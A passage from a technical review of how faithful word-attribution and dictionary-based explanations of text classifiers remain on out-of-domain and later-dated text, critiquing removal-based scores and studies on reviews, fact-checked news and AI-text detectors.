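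Scaled attention is the exception, beating random words on both measures in all 18 tests, usually by a wide margin. But its advantage can shrink on out-of-domain text. For the classifier trained on IMDB, scaled attention's comprehensiveness is 3.0 times the random score in-domain, 2.1 times on Yelp and 1.7 times on SST.

Scaled attention did worse in a second experiment, in which Chrysostomou and Aletras trained new classifiers that received only the words an explainer had selected. When trained on 10% of the words from each Yelp review, the classifier using scaled attention reached an F1 of 0.59 on SST, compared with 0.67 to 0.70 for the other four methods. Across all the datasets, they found no consistent relationship between the faithfulness scores and the new classifiers' performance. Words that explain one classifier need not be the best words for training another, so this result doesn't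 prove the faithfulness scores wrong.

They also compared the words that differently trained classifiers appeared to use on the same reviews. On IMDB reviews, the top tenth of words for the IMDB and Yelp classifiers overlapped by 61% under Integrated Gradients but only 21% under scaled attention, compared with 10% for random lists. Removing the words that Integrated Gradients selected had only slightly more effect than removing random ones. The high overlap may therefore arise because the method selects much the same words whichever classifier it explains, rather than because both classifiers use the same words.

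Some of the examples look more useful. For the review "Work great and sound good", scaled attention highlighted "sound good" for the two classifiers trained on music-related products, but mostly "Work great" for the one trained on pantry goods. If those highlights are faithful, a reader can see from them that the pantry classifier relies on general praise because it never learned that sound matters.

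### How low confidence can inflate the score

The normalisation may explain part of the rise, because *D* shrinks as the classifier's confidence in the full text falls. The table is based on an assumed score of 0.5 for an empty input. Its middle columns show what happens when removing or keeping the top words lowers confidence by 0.05.

| Confidence | *D* | Comprehensiveness after a fall of 0.05 | Sufficiency after a fall of 0.05 | Comprehensiveness after losing a quarter of the log-odds |
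|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.20 |
| 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The same fall in confidence gives a comprehensiveness more than four times as high when the initial confidence is 0.60 as when it is 0.95. For an article with an initial confidence of 0.52, a fall of 0.01 would give a comprehensiveness of 0.50.

The last column is perhaps more realistic for random deletion, which removes a similar share of the evidence from every text. The score still more than doubles between 0.95 and 0.60, because a very confident classifier can lose a quarter of its evidence and hardly change its probability. Neither effect depends on how well an explainer chose the words.

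This explanation is an inference from the formula. Chrysostomou and Aletras do not discuss low confidence as a cause of the higher scores, and their results only partly fit it. If low confidence were the main cause, random words should get higher comprehensiveness and lower sufficiency on unfamiliar reviews, which happens in 7 of the 12 pairs. The clearest exception is the Yelp classifier on SST, where random sufficiency rises from 0.23 to 0.41, whereas a smaller *D* would lower it.

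The calibration errors in the same study allow a rough check, because a classifier's average confidence can't differ from its accuracy by more than its expected calibration error. The Yelp classifier's average confidence was therefore about 0.95 to 0.99 on Yelp and 0.78 to 0.95 on SST. If it was overconfident on SST, as classifiers often are on unfamiliar text, its average confidence may have barely fallen.

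A few near ties could still raise the average score, because the formula normalises each text separately. Suppose removing words lowers confidence by 0.05 on each of 100 texts. If all of them start at 0.95, the average comprehensiveness is 0.11. If ten start at 0.55 instead, the average comprehensiveness rises to 0.20, while average confidence falls only to 0.91. Publishing the falls in confidence before normalisation, grouped by original confidence, would show how much near ties affect the average score.

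The assumption about empty inputs also affects the score. Between 87% and 94% of the Amazon test reviews are positive, so a classifier might well give an empty review a 0.90 probability of being positive. *D* would then be only 0.05 for a review labelled positive with a confidence of 0.95, and a fall of 0.05 in confidence would score a perfect 1.00. A news classifier that labels nearly everything on an unfamiliar topic as fake could have the same problem, even when it is very confident.

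The random baseline helps because, for a single text, dividing an explainer's score by the random score cancels *D*. Subtracting the random score leaves *D* in place, so a small *D* also magnifies the difference. But subtraction is better at removing a fixed penalty for unnatural input, which would affect both scores equally. Reporting both comparisons and the raw falls would be safer than relying on either comparison alone.

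The tests change the length of the text as well as its subject, much as a move from headlines to full articles would. SST sentences average 17 words, Yelp reviews about 153 and IMDB reviews about 247, so removing 10% of the words takes roughly two from an SST sentence and 25 from an IMDB review.

### Different limits for different texts

Even a perfect explainer can't get the same score on every text. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) show this in *Normalized AOPC* with two weighted sums of four inputs. The weights are 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4 in the first, and 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 in the second. Both sums equal 1 when all the inputs are present, and the correct attributions are the weights.

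Removing the inputs from most to least important lowers the first formula's output by 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, an average of 0.75. The second formula's output falls by 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, an average of 0.90. The second explanation scores higher only because the second formula depends mostly on one input. The same could happen with unfamiliar news if a classifier recognises only a few words in an article.

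The limits also vary between real classifiers. On very short Yelp reviews, the highest possible average fall was around 0.3 for a RoBERTa classifier trained on IMDB and 0.8 for a BERT classifier trained on Yelp. A score of 0.25 would be close to perfect for the first but poor for the second. Only the first classifier was working out-of-domain, but the two also differ in architecture, so the gap can't be attributed to domain shift.

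Edin and colleagues propose searching for the word orders that give the lowest and highest possible scores, and then rescaling:

$$\frac{\text{score} - \text{lowest}}{\text{highest} - \text{lowest}}$$

This often changed which classifier appeared to have the most faithful explanations, but rarely changed the ranking of explainers for the same classifier. The tests included LIME and Kernel SHAP but did not compare the same classifier's explanations on familiar and unfamiliar text.

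They list the work of Chrysostomou and Aletras among eleven studies whose conclusions may need re-examining. The criticism applies only partly, because each in-domain test used the same classifier as its out-of-domain counterparts. But the limits on the scores also depend on the text, so the scores could still have risen because those limits changed. The comparison of five explainers on one classifier and one dataset is much less open to this criticism.

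Rescaling is slow. A text of 100 words took about a minute with a narrow search, and one of 512 tokens took about ten minutes. For AG-News, the only news collection in the study, the search had to be 200 times as wide to give stable limits. Rescaling also does not solve the problem of near ties. If no order of removal changes confidence by more than 0.01, the method stretches that range to run from 0 to 1.

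### A study that seems to disagree

*Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification* (Li, He and colleagues, 2023) used the same six datasets and five attribution methods, but reported that scores were higher in-domain for every dataset except Yelp. Most of this conflict is only apparent.

They compare ordinary BERT classifiers with classifiers trained by a new method, REGEX. The scores for the ordinary classifiers match those of Chrysostomou and Aletras to the last digit, so they don't provide a second measurement. The statement about higher in-domain scores must refer to the REGEX classifiers.

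For the REGEX classifiers, sufficiency is higher in-domain in 29 of 55 comparisons, lower in 15 and tied in 11. Comprehensiveness is higher out-of-domain in 29 of the 55. For the classifier trained on SST, the comprehensiveness of scaled attention rises from 0.56 in-domain to 0.75 on IMDB and 0.70 on Yelp. Both studies found that comprehensiveness often rises on out-of-domain reviews while sufficiency often falls.

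The setup could easily explain the remaining differences. REGEX changes the classifier itself. Li and colleagues also trained for 10 epochs instead of 3, and say they averaged over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words, which gives more weight to very short selections.

REGEX adds two kinds of training. The first makes the classifier less sensitive to small changes in its input. The second uses Integrated Gradients to rank the words in each training text, masks the lowest-ranked 15%, and trains the classifier's attention to match the ranking on both the original and the masked text. This takes about 2.1 times as long as ordinary training. The table shows comprehensiveness for the classifiers trained on Yelp.

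| Test reviews | Random, ordinary | Random, REGEX | DeepLift, ordinary | DeepLift, REGEX | DeepLift ÷ random, REGEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp (in-domain) | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.63 | 6.3 |
| SST | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.55 | 3.4 |
| IMDB | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.70 | 5.4 |

These gains are far too large to attribute to the random baseline, which falls. DeepLift's advantage over random words still shrinks on unfamiliar reviews, but it remains much larger than with the ordinary classifier.

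Most of the improvement seems to come from making the classifier less sensitive to small changes. When Li and colleagues left that part out for SST, DeepLift's comprehensiveness fell from 0.52 to 0.17, but it fell only to 0.44 when they left out the explanation-based training. They ran this comparison only in-domain.

REGEX does not help every explainer. For the classifier trained on pantry reviews and tested on musical instruments, it lowered the comprehensiveness of Integrated Gradients from 0.30 to 0.16, just above the random score of 0.14, and that of attention from 0.40 to 0.13. Li and colleagues acknowledge such decreases on some datasets. REGEX also doesn't consistently improve the classifier's labelling of unfamiliar reviews. F1 rose from 0.858 to 0.880 for the classifier trained on IMDB and tested on SST, but fell from 0.886 to 0.862 for the one trained on Yelp and tested on IMDB.

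Training on masked texts makes the sufficiency scores harder to interpret, much as training on damaged text did for the results of Hase and colleagues. On musical instrument reviews, the sufficiency of random words rose from 0.16 to 0.52 in-domain, which suggests that the REGEX classifier had learned to keep its label when most of the text was missing.

REGEX also produces a new classifier, so its explanations don't show a newsroom why the old one labelled an article fake. They may also differ from the explanations of another REGEX classifier. Li and colleagues trained classifiers from four random starting points and compared the top quarter of words under scaled attention. Of the words on either of two classifiers' lists, 33% to 44% appeared on both for ordinary classifiers and 41% to 56% with REGEX.

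### Adapting the explainer to new text

Another approach is to adjust the explainer and leave the model unchanged. *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) does this for explainers that describe a language model's internal activity. These explainers break the activity at one layer into a small number of features from a large learned dictionary, rather than scoring the words of the input. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the model's internal space, and some may correspond to a recognisable idea, such as a nationality.

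According to Lim and colleagues, the model uses different directions on unfamiliar text, so a dictionary learned from familiar text no longer fits. They measure the mismatch as the distance between the dictionary's main directions and those of the model's internal activity on the new text. They prove that as the mismatch grows, the dictionary's main directions miss more of this activity.

Their method first rotates the dictionary towards the new directions. In most of their tests, it then refits the dictionary to reproduce the model's activity on the new text, while limiting how far the dictionary moves. The same features stay active with the same strengths, but their directions change. The method needs about 2,000 samples of internal activity and no labels, and takes less than three seconds for the two smaller models they tested.

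Comprehensiveness is how far the model's raw score for the next word falls when the 32 most important features are removed, divided by the change when all the features are removed. It can exceed 1 because some of the features left in place may lower the word's score. The table gives the results for transcoders, one of the two kinds of dictionary tested.

| Model and dictionary | Familiar text | Newer web text | Financial filings | Prompts designed to cause false answers |
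|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, original | 1.011 | 1.017 | 1.025 | 0.737 |
| GPT-2 Small, adapted | 1.109 | 1.494 | 1.618 | 0.963 |
| Pythia-1.4B, original | 0.746 | 1.091 | 0.828 | 1.021 |
| Pythia-1.4B, adapted | 0.820 | 1.354 | 1.652 | 1.693 |

Adaptation raises every score, but the original dictionaries also score higher on unfamiliar text in five of the six comparisons, two of them by very little. This is puzzling, as it was with the reviews, because the mismatch is supposed to make the explanations worse. Lim and colleagues report no baseline with randomly chosen features, so it is hard to tell how much of the increase is real.

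Reducing the mismatch is not enough to raise comprehensiveness. On the prompts designed to cause false answers, rotating GPT-2's dictionary without refitting removed the measured mismatch completely, but comprehensiveness fell from 0.74 to 0.44. The method's settings were also chosen partly by checking comprehensiveness on separate samples of the new text, so the method was tuned towards the measure used to judge it. On a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B, comprehensiveness rose only from 0.789 to 0.794.

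Their evaluation excludes any example where removing all the features changes the model's raw score by less than 0.1, which prevents division by a number close to zero. A similar rule would be easy to add to tests of news classifiers and would stop near ties from inflating the average, but it would also exclude many of the articles with scores close to 0.5.

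## Word-removal tests on news from later years

A newsroom may use a classifier for years after its developers collected the training data. In *On the Impact of Temporal Concept Drift on Model Explanations*, Zhao, Chrysostomou, Bontcheva and Aletras tested how well explanations still work on newer texts. They used the same two removal scores and five attribution methods as Chrysostomou and Aletras's study of reviews, and added LIME and two variants of SHAP. Three of their six datasets contain news or fact-checked claims.

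### Three news collections split by date

The researchers trained BERT on the older part of each collection, then tested it on other texts from the same period and on two sets of later texts.

| Collection | Training texts | Same-period test | First later test | Second later test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 9,358, Aug 2004 to Dec 2006 | 9,358, same dates | 9,358, Jan to Dec 2007 | 9,358, Jan and Feb 2008 |
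| X-FACT | 7,232, Apr 1995 to Aug 2016 | 1,204, Jan 2007 to Aug 2016 | 1,205, Aug 2016 to Sep 2017 | 1,204, Sep 2017 to Nov 2018 |
| FactCheck | 7,446, Sep 1995 to May 2019 | 1,241, Aug 1996 to May 2019 | 1,368, May 2019 to May 2020 | 1,368, May 2020 to Jul 2021 |

AG News contains short news items labeled with one of four topics. X-FACT contains short statements rated from true to false (the paper lists five ratings in one place and six in another). FactCheck contains stories labeled as truthful or as misinformation, so it is the only dataset whose task closely resembles fake-news detection. The other three datasets contain Amazon reviews of digital music, Amazon reviews of pantry goods, and Yelp reviews.

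For each collection, the same five BERT classifiers, trained from different random seeds, labelled all three test sets. The later texts come from the same collections as the training data, so they are out-of-domain mainly because of their date. In FactCheck, the middle date of the last test set is October 2020, four and a half years after that of the training set.

### Scores that did not follow accuracy

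Zhao and colleagues expected both removal scores, which measure changes in confidence, to fall on later texts. They reasoned that a classifier makes more mistakes on newer texts, so a well-calibrated one should be less confident about them.

The table gives results for four of the eight methods. Each cell shows sufficiency, then comprehensiveness, as multiples of the score for random words, so 1 means no better than random. F1 is an average over the labels.

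| Test set | F1 | Scaled attention | Integrated Gradients | LIME | GradientSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, same period | 0.891 | 1.51 / 2.95 | 1.31 / 1.97 | 0.98 / 1.22 | 0.97 / 1.03 |
| AG News, 2007 | 0.875 | 1.48 / 2.96 | 1.29 / 1.97 | 1.06 / 1.43 | 0.97 / 1.01 |
| AG News, 2008 | 0.855 | 1.49 / 3.08 | 1.25 / 1.99 | 1.02 / 1.38 | 0.97 / 1.02 |
| X-FACT, same period | 0.382 | 1.16 / 1.64 | 1.03 / 1.19 | 1.03 / 1.05 | 0.95 / 0.96 |
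| X-FACT, 2016–17 | 0.374 | 1.15 / 1.74 | 1.04 / 1.24 | 1.03 / 1.06 | 0.95 / 1.00 |
| X-FACT, 2017–18 | 0.382 | 1.14 / 1.58 | 1.02 / 1.10 | 1.03 / 1.01 | 0.95 / 0.92 |
| FactCheck, same period | 0.711 | 2.80 / 2.85 | 1.48 / 1.96 | 1.06 / 0.96 | 1.03 / 1.08 |
| FactCheck, 2019–20 | 0.706 | 1.15 / 0.99 | 1.00 / 0.94 | 1.04 / 1.03 | 0.88 / 1.01 |
| FactCheck, 2020–21 | 0.735 | 1.26 / 1.06 | 1.23 / 0.91 | 1.24 / 1.00 | 0.96 / 0.98 |

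F1 clearly fell on only one of the three datasets, AG News, and the results there contradict the hypothesis. Between the same-period test and 2008, comprehensiveness rose for seven of the eight methods. Sufficiency rose for four, fell for three and stayed the same for one.

On FactCheck, the explanation scores fell even though F1 did not, so a newsroom that monitored only F1 would have missed the drop. Between the same-period test and 2019–20, 15 of the 16 scores fell. The comprehensiveness of scaled attention, the best method in most of the tests, fell from 2.85 times the random baseline to 0.99 times. Zhao and colleagues write that scaled attention beat the random baseline by a large margin in all settings, but their appendix contradicts this for later FactCheck stories.

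On X-FACT, hardly any score moved by more than 0.1. The classifier was poor in every period, with an F1 below 0.4.

The hypothesis had weak points from the start. The study does not report average confidence, so confidence may not have fallen, and when confidence does fall, normalisation can raise the scores. The hypothesis also predicts a change that affects all words equally, and dividing by the random score removes much of any such change.

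The same division makes the FactCheck result hard to interpret. Normalised sufficiency cannot exceed 1, so

$$\frac{\text{sufficiency of the explainer's words}}{\text{sufficiency of random words}} \le \frac{1}{\text{sufficiency of random words}}$$

If random words score 0.8, even a perfect explainer gets a ratio of only 1.25. The ratio of 2.80 in the same-period test means that random words scored at most about 0.36 there. The later ratio of 1.15 could mean that scaled attention chose worse words, or that random words had become much better at preserving the label, in which case the explainer might be as faithful as before. Telling these apart requires the random scores, but the appendix gives only ratios.

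The ratios can also vary a lot within the same period. When Zhao and colleagues trained another set of classifiers on FactCheck stories from all years and tested them on the same years, scaled attention's comprehensiveness was 4.67 times the random score. This ratio is 1.82 higher than in the other same-period test, a difference almost as large as the drop of 1.86 on later news. Still, both same-period ratios are far above 1, while both ratios on later news are close to 1.

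### LIME and the SHAP variants

On later news, 11 of LIME's 12 scores are above the random baseline of 1 and the other is exactly 1, so Zhao and colleagues' claim that LIME and GradientSHAP fail to score above random is wrong for LIME on this news. But nine of the 12 scores are within 0.06 of random, and the appendix gives no margins of error for the ratios. LIME has a clear advantage over random only in comprehensiveness on AG News (1.43 and 1.38) and in sufficiency on the last FactCheck set (1.24), where it nearly matches scaled attention.

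The claim fits the reviews much better. Ten of LIME's 12 scores on later reviews were below random, with a sufficiency as low as 0.56 on pantry goods. But five of its six scores on same-period reviews were also below random, as were two of its six on same-period news (sufficiency on AG News and comprehensiveness on FactCheck). The passage of time therefore did not cause LIME's failures.

LIME chooses words by deleting them, so it should have an advantage in a deletion test. Its poor results may come from using too few perturbed copies, which would make its ranking noisy. The published settings do not give the number of copies.

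GradientSHAP did worse. On later news, its sufficiency was below random in all six tests. Its comprehensiveness was above random in three tests, by at most 0.02, equal in one and below in two. It was no better on news from the same period, where three of its six scores were below random and the best was 1.08. DeepLiftSHAP scored between 0.91 and 1.15 on later news.

These results do not cover Kernel SHAP, which deletes words. GradientSHAP instead averages gradients at random points between the text and a set of reference inputs, and DeepLiftSHAP averages DeepLift scores over such references. The ranking of explainers may also change with the classifier. When Siwek and colleagues removed words from ISOT articles, SHAP had the highest comprehensiveness of three methods for the LSTM (0.086, against 0.014 for Integrated Gradients and 0.007 for LIME) but the lowest for the CNN (0.127, against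 0.287 for Integrated Gradients and 0.173 for LIME).

### A second classifier as a check on sufficiency

Zhao and colleagues checked how far to trust sufficiency by giving the explainer's top words to a second classifier. Unlike the first, this classifier had trained only on such fragments. If the words contain what the first classifier needed, the second should reproduce its labels. The idea comes from *The Explanation Game* (2020) by Treviso and Martins, who call the second classifier a "layperson".

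The second classifier came from FRESH, a method proposed in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (Jain, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2020). FRESH trains one model on full texts and uses it only to score the words. It then trains a separate classifier on only the highest-scoring words, in this case 20% of each text. An AG News item averages about 30 words, so that classifier receives roughly six.

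Zhao and colleagues compared words chosen by scaled attention, input-times-gradient and DeepLift. They expected DeepLift to do worst because its sufficiency scores were the lowest. The table gives those scores, again as multiples of the random baseline, and the second classifiers' F1 against the true labels.

| Test set | DeepLift sufficiency | Input-times-gradient sufficiency | F1, full text | F1, scaled attention words | F1, DeepLift words | F1, input-times-gradient words |
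|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, same period | 0.93 | 1.32 | 0.891 | 0.870 | 0.867 | 0.815 |
| AG News, 2007 | 0.97 | 1.29 | 0.875 | 0.846 | 0.836 | 0.750 |
| AG News, 2008 | 0.97 | 1.26 | 0.855 | 0.833 | 0.816 | 0.737 |
| X-FACT, same period | 0.91 | 1.02 | 0.382 | 0.325 | 0.283 | 0.272 |
| X-FACT, 2016–17 | 0.98 | 1.03 | 0.374 | 0.326 | 0.214 | 0.183 |
| X-FACT, 2017–18 | 0.96 | 1.02 | 0.382 | 0.300 | 0.216 | 0.244 |
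| FactCheck, same period | 1.17 | 1.41 | 0.711 | 0.718 | 0.647 | 0.532 |
| FactCheck, 2019–20 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.706 | 0.721 | 0.670 | 0.459 |
| FactCheck, 2020–21 | 1.00 | 1.22 | 0.735 | 0.742 | 0.657 | 0.428 |

DeepLift had the lower sufficiency in all nine tests, but its words gave the better second classifier in eight. The results were similar when the researchers compared the second classifier's labels with the first's instead of the true labels. On later Yelp reviews, the two classifiers agreed on about 80% of texts with DeepLift's words and only 55% with input-times-gradient's. With scaled attention's words, they agreed on nearly all FactCheck stories in every period, including the later ones where the removal scores had fallen almost to the random level.

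Zhao and colleagues conclude that sufficiency cannot be trusted on text from a later period and may be unreliable on familiar text too. The second point deserves more emphasis, because the two measures already gave conflicting results on text from the same period. The same doubts should apply to comprehensiveness, which also ranks DeepLift below input-times-gradient in all nine tests.

However, the second classifier may be misleading, because the first classifier read the whole text before it scored the words, and its choice of words can reveal its label. Suppose an explainer always keeps "the" when the first classifier's label is "fake" and "of" when it is "real". A second classifier could learn to reproduce every label from these words, even if neither word had affected the first classifier. *Don't be fooled* (2023) describes this problem, known as label leakage, and recommends training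 the second classifier on randomly masked inputs, so that it cannot learn which words a particular explainer keeps for each label.

Classifiers can learn from meaningless selections. In *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) trained a predictor on a randomly chosen 10% of each beer review. It reached about 95% accuracy on these fragments, whereas a classifier trained on full reviews reached about 58%. The predictor did badly on validation texts, so it had mostly learned accidental patterns. Zhao and colleagues used separate test texts, which rules out memorisation, but regular patterns in an explainer's selections would carry over to new texts.

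On FactCheck stories from all years, the second classifier reached an F1 of 0.839 with the fifth of the words that DeepLift selected, compared with 0.744 for BERT on the full text. This result is suspicious because selecting words cannot add information about whether a story is true. The selection may have removed distracting text or passed on hints from the first model, or BERT may have trained badly on the full stories. The study has no second classifier trained on random words, so we don't know how much DeepLift's choice of words helped.

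*Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2025) gives another reason to doubt sufficiency. The study measured it for words that people had marked as important in six datasets, none of them a fake-news collection. It concludes that the score largely reflects the influence of the words left out. On average, the marked words alone lowered BERT's confidence but raised that of ModernBERT, a newer model, even though the words were the same for both. The formula in the Zhao study treats any rise in confidence as no change, so a text where confidence rises gets a perfect score.

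A low sufficiency score is therefore not enough to reject an explainer, nor is a successful second classifier enough to accept one.

### Models that select words before predicting

Another option is to use the second classifier as the news classifier. An editor would then see every word it had received, which is why Jain and colleagues call its explanations faithful by construction. They remain faithful even if the scores used to select the words are unfaithful to the first model. But, as with REGEX, they explain only the new classifier, not the one a newsroom already uses. They also don't show why the first model selected those words.

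Using the words selected by scaled attention, FRESH did as well on later FactCheck stories as BERT did on the full text, and was only 0.02 to 0.03 behind on later AG News items. It did worse on X-FACT, and worse on all three datasets when it used the words selected by input-times-gradient. The FactCheck and AG News results with scaled attention are the study's most encouraging for news, although the check for label leakage would be worth running on them too.

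Zhao and colleagues also tested HardKUMA and SPECTRA, two models that learn to select words and predict labels together. They describe such models as mostly robust over time, but on FactCheck both models scored low from the start. HardKUMA's F1 fell from 0.473 to 0.419 and SPECTRA's from 0.505 to 0.432, which is roughly what guessing would give. HardKUMA also appears to have kept about 79% of the words, which is too many to explain much about its predictions.

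*Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) trains its classifier on unaltered text to avoid losing accuracy, and argues that the selected words then explain the classification instead of determining it. But the classifier also processes the other words, so the method can't guarantee that they had no effect.

### From "web" and "site" to "video" and "post"

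Zhao and colleagues also compared the words that scaled attention selected most often from FactCheck stories. These included "web", "site" and "published" in the same-period test, and "video", "social" and "post" in the stories from 2020–21. The researchers interpret this difference as a sign of a change in how misinformation spreads, which the explanations reflected even though the classifier was trained only on stories from before May 2019.

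The change shows that the explainer wasn't highlighting the same fixed list of words in every period, but not that the classifier had adapted to social media. If "video" appeared in 5% of the older stories and 15% of the later ones, an explainer that picked words at random would also highlight it about three times as often. Comparing the selected words with the words' overall frequency in each period would separate the two effects, but the study shows only the selected words.

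The removal scores are another reason for caution, because on news from 2020–21, deleting the words that scaled attention selected lowered the classifier's confidence only 1.06 times as much as deleting random words. The word clouds also don't show whether "video" counted towards misinformation or towards truth. An editor could use the clouds to see what the newer stories are about, but would need signed attributions or deletion tests to learn how the classifier uses those words.

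### Newer tests on dated material

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated this experiment on news. In the closest newer test, *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, Ozechi (2026) trained a fraud detector on the oldest 60% of a dataset of card transactions and split the rest into four later periods of 59,054 each. In each period, between 54% and 70% of the input features had changed significantly, but Ozechi found no significant change in how they related to fraud.

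Ozechi tested each explanation by replacing the five most important features with typical values from the training data and measuring how much the detector's score changed. Explanations from an older detector still identified features that mattered to a retrained one, but they were consistently less faithful than new explanations. The gap did not grow over time. If the same holds for text, a newsroom that retrains its classifier should generate new explanations for old stories instead of relying on saved highlights. But this is only a reasonable guess, because the detector and explainer work very differently from a text classifier with LIME.

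More recent news with known dates is available for a proper test. *LiveFact* (2026), a fake-news benchmark for language models, tested eight open models on its December 2025 update, and the results matched those from November. It measured how well the models labelled claims, not which words they relied on.

ISOT would be a poor choice for such a test, even though its articles have dates. Verma found that 2,926 of its fake articles fall outside the period covered by its real ones. A classifier could learn that names and events from outside that period indicate fake news, and a faithful explainer would highlight words that reflect only the article's date.

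## Comparing explanations between corpora

Some studies compare which words or features rank highest in two corpora. If researchers explain one trained classifier on both corpora, any difference comes from the texts or from noise in the explainer. If they train and explain a separate classifier on each corpus, a difference reflects what each classifier learned, and the explained texts may all be in-domain. This was the case for two Brazilian news collections, where some political words indicated opposite classes and each collection had its own classifier.

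### One classifier on two corpora

Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation Shift*, give an example where a correct explanation changes although the model and its overall spread of scores stay the same. The model adds two numbers, $f(x) = x_1 + x_2$. In the training data, $x_1$ lies between 0 and 1 and $x_2$ between 1 and 2. In the new data the two ranges are swapped, so the sums have the same distribution as before. With the training data as SHAP's comparison collection, the attributions are

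$$\phi_1 = x_1 - 0.5, \qquad \phi_2 = x_2 - 1.5$$

Both average zero on the training data but +1 and −1 on the new data. The explainer's attributions are correct, because they follow exactly from a known formula.

Explanations can differ between news corpora even when the classifier's scores don't. Suppose a classifier adds 2 to the log-odds of "fake" for the word "video" and 2 for "getty". If, of these two words, the political articles contain only "video" and the health stories only "getty", both groups get the same scores, but a faithful explainer must highlight different words in each.

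Mougan and colleagues prove that two inputs with different scores must have different SHAP values, because the values add up to the score minus a fixed base value. They use this to monitor models without labelled data. They train a second classifier to predict from the SHAP values alone whether an input is familiar or new. If it does no better than chance, they conclude that the model treats both groups alike. They tested the method on tables of numbers, not text. On news, it could detect that a classifier was using different evidence, but not that the explanations had become less faithful.

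*Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to find shortcuts by applying one classifier to pairs of datasets. Shortcuts are words that correlate with a label in one dataset without being a reason for it. The researchers averaged each word's attention score over each dataset, rescaled the two sets of averages and subtracted one from the other. For example, "good" should matter in any set of reviews, while "Spielberg" should matter only in film reviews.

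A word can matter in only one kind of review and still be a good reason for a label, as "delicious" is for calling a restaurant review positive. Wang and colleagues therefore replaced each suspect word with synonyms and checked whether accuracy changed. In one complaint about a product for storing bread, replacing "bread" with "loaf" changed the label from negative to positive. This work used reviews, but a word like "vaccine" could raise the same problem in health news.

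Researchers often call an explainer unreliable if its attributions change when a few synonyms are swapped but the label stays the same. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, object that the classifier may really have used different words for the two versions. With two labels, even random reasoning would give the same label half the time.

They tested this with a two-part model. One part selected about 20% of the words in a film-review sentence, and the other predicted the label from those words alone. They then searched for synonym swaps that kept the label but changed the selection as much as possible. With 10% of the words swapped, the old and new selections overlapped by only 0.32 on average (1 is a perfect match), and 32% of sentences had an edited version whose selection shared no words with the original selection. Because they deliberately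 searched for bad cases, ordinary edits should have smaller effects.

Ju and colleagues suggest leaving out low-confidence predictions when testing an explainer's consistency, because a classifier's reasoning is more random when it is less certain. That would exclude the articles with scores near 0.5. It would only partly help on unfamiliar news, where classifiers can be confident and wrong.

A changed explanation shows that the explainer failed only if there is separate evidence that the classifier still relies on the same words. Suppose the explainer switches from highlighting "video" to highlighting "getty" on health stories that contain both. If deleting "getty" changes the classifier's score and deleting "video" does not, the new highlights probably reflect what the classifier relies on. The opposite result would count against the explainer.

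### Detectors of AI-written text

In *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026) compared separately trained detectors that use 30 linguistic features, such as sentence length and the number of paragraphs, instead of individual words. They trained four kinds of detector on PAN CLEF, a collection of essays, news and fiction, and four on COLING, which includes Wikipedia, Reddit and scientific papers. The table gives F1, and its last row shows what a detector would score by labelling every text as AI-written.

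| Detector | PAN CLEF to PAN CLEF | PAN CLEF to COLING | COLING to COLING | COLING to PAN CLEF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| XGBoost | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Random forest | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Logistic regression | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Everything labelled AI | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.78 |

The score of XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, fell from 0.969 to 0.672 when it was trained on PAN CLEF and tested on COLING instead of PAN CLEF. Pudasaini and colleagues suggest that detectors trained on COLING may generalise better, since their scores did not fall much on PAN CLEF. But most of those scores are close to the last row, so there was little performance to lose.

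SHAP ranked the diversity of parts of speech (nouns, verbs and so on) highest for the PAN CLEF detector. For the COLING detector, the top features were the number of paragraphs and the gzip ratio, which measures how much a text shrinks when compressed. Pudasaini and colleagues conclude that the detectors learned patterns specific to each dataset, because the signs of machine writing should otherwise be the same in both.

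That conclusion is plausible, but the rankings alone don't prove it. A real sign of machine writing could help distinguish machine text from the old novels in PAN CLEF but not from Wikipedia articles. The researchers also chose the 30 features separately for each corpus from a pool of 38. Any two sets share at least 22 features, so this selection can explain only part of the difference between the rankings.

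The most important feature, part-of-speech diversity, may also contain an error. Pudasaini and colleagues define it as an entropy, which measures how evenly a text uses the different parts of speech. The average for human texts is 2.3 in PAN CLEF but 12.0 in COLING, where human texts average 260 words. A text of that length can't have an entropy much above 8 bits, so the feature was probably calculated differently for the two corpora. This could have changed its rank and made the PAN CLEF detectors do worse on COLING.

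The COLING ranking still helps diagnose the classifier's errors. Among 10,000 COLING texts, the random forest wrongly flagged 2,753 of the 3,720 human texts (74%) as AI. The human texts it recognised had a median of 17 paragraphs, while those it flagged had a median of one, the same as the AI texts it caught. The SHAP values for the two kinds of error also differed most on the number of paragraphs. A writer whose line breaks were lost in copying could be accused of using AI, and the explanation would show that the low paragraph count was the reason.

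These SHAP results describe each detector on its own corpus. The study did not explain the PAN CLEF detector's predictions on COLING, where it failed. The study also tested Reuters news articles from a third collection, on which the best single PAN CLEF detector scored 0.56 and the best COLING detector scored 0.86. Combining the four detectors raised these scores to 0.97 and 0.91. The study gives no SHAP results for the Reuters articles.

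### How much explanations vary without a shift

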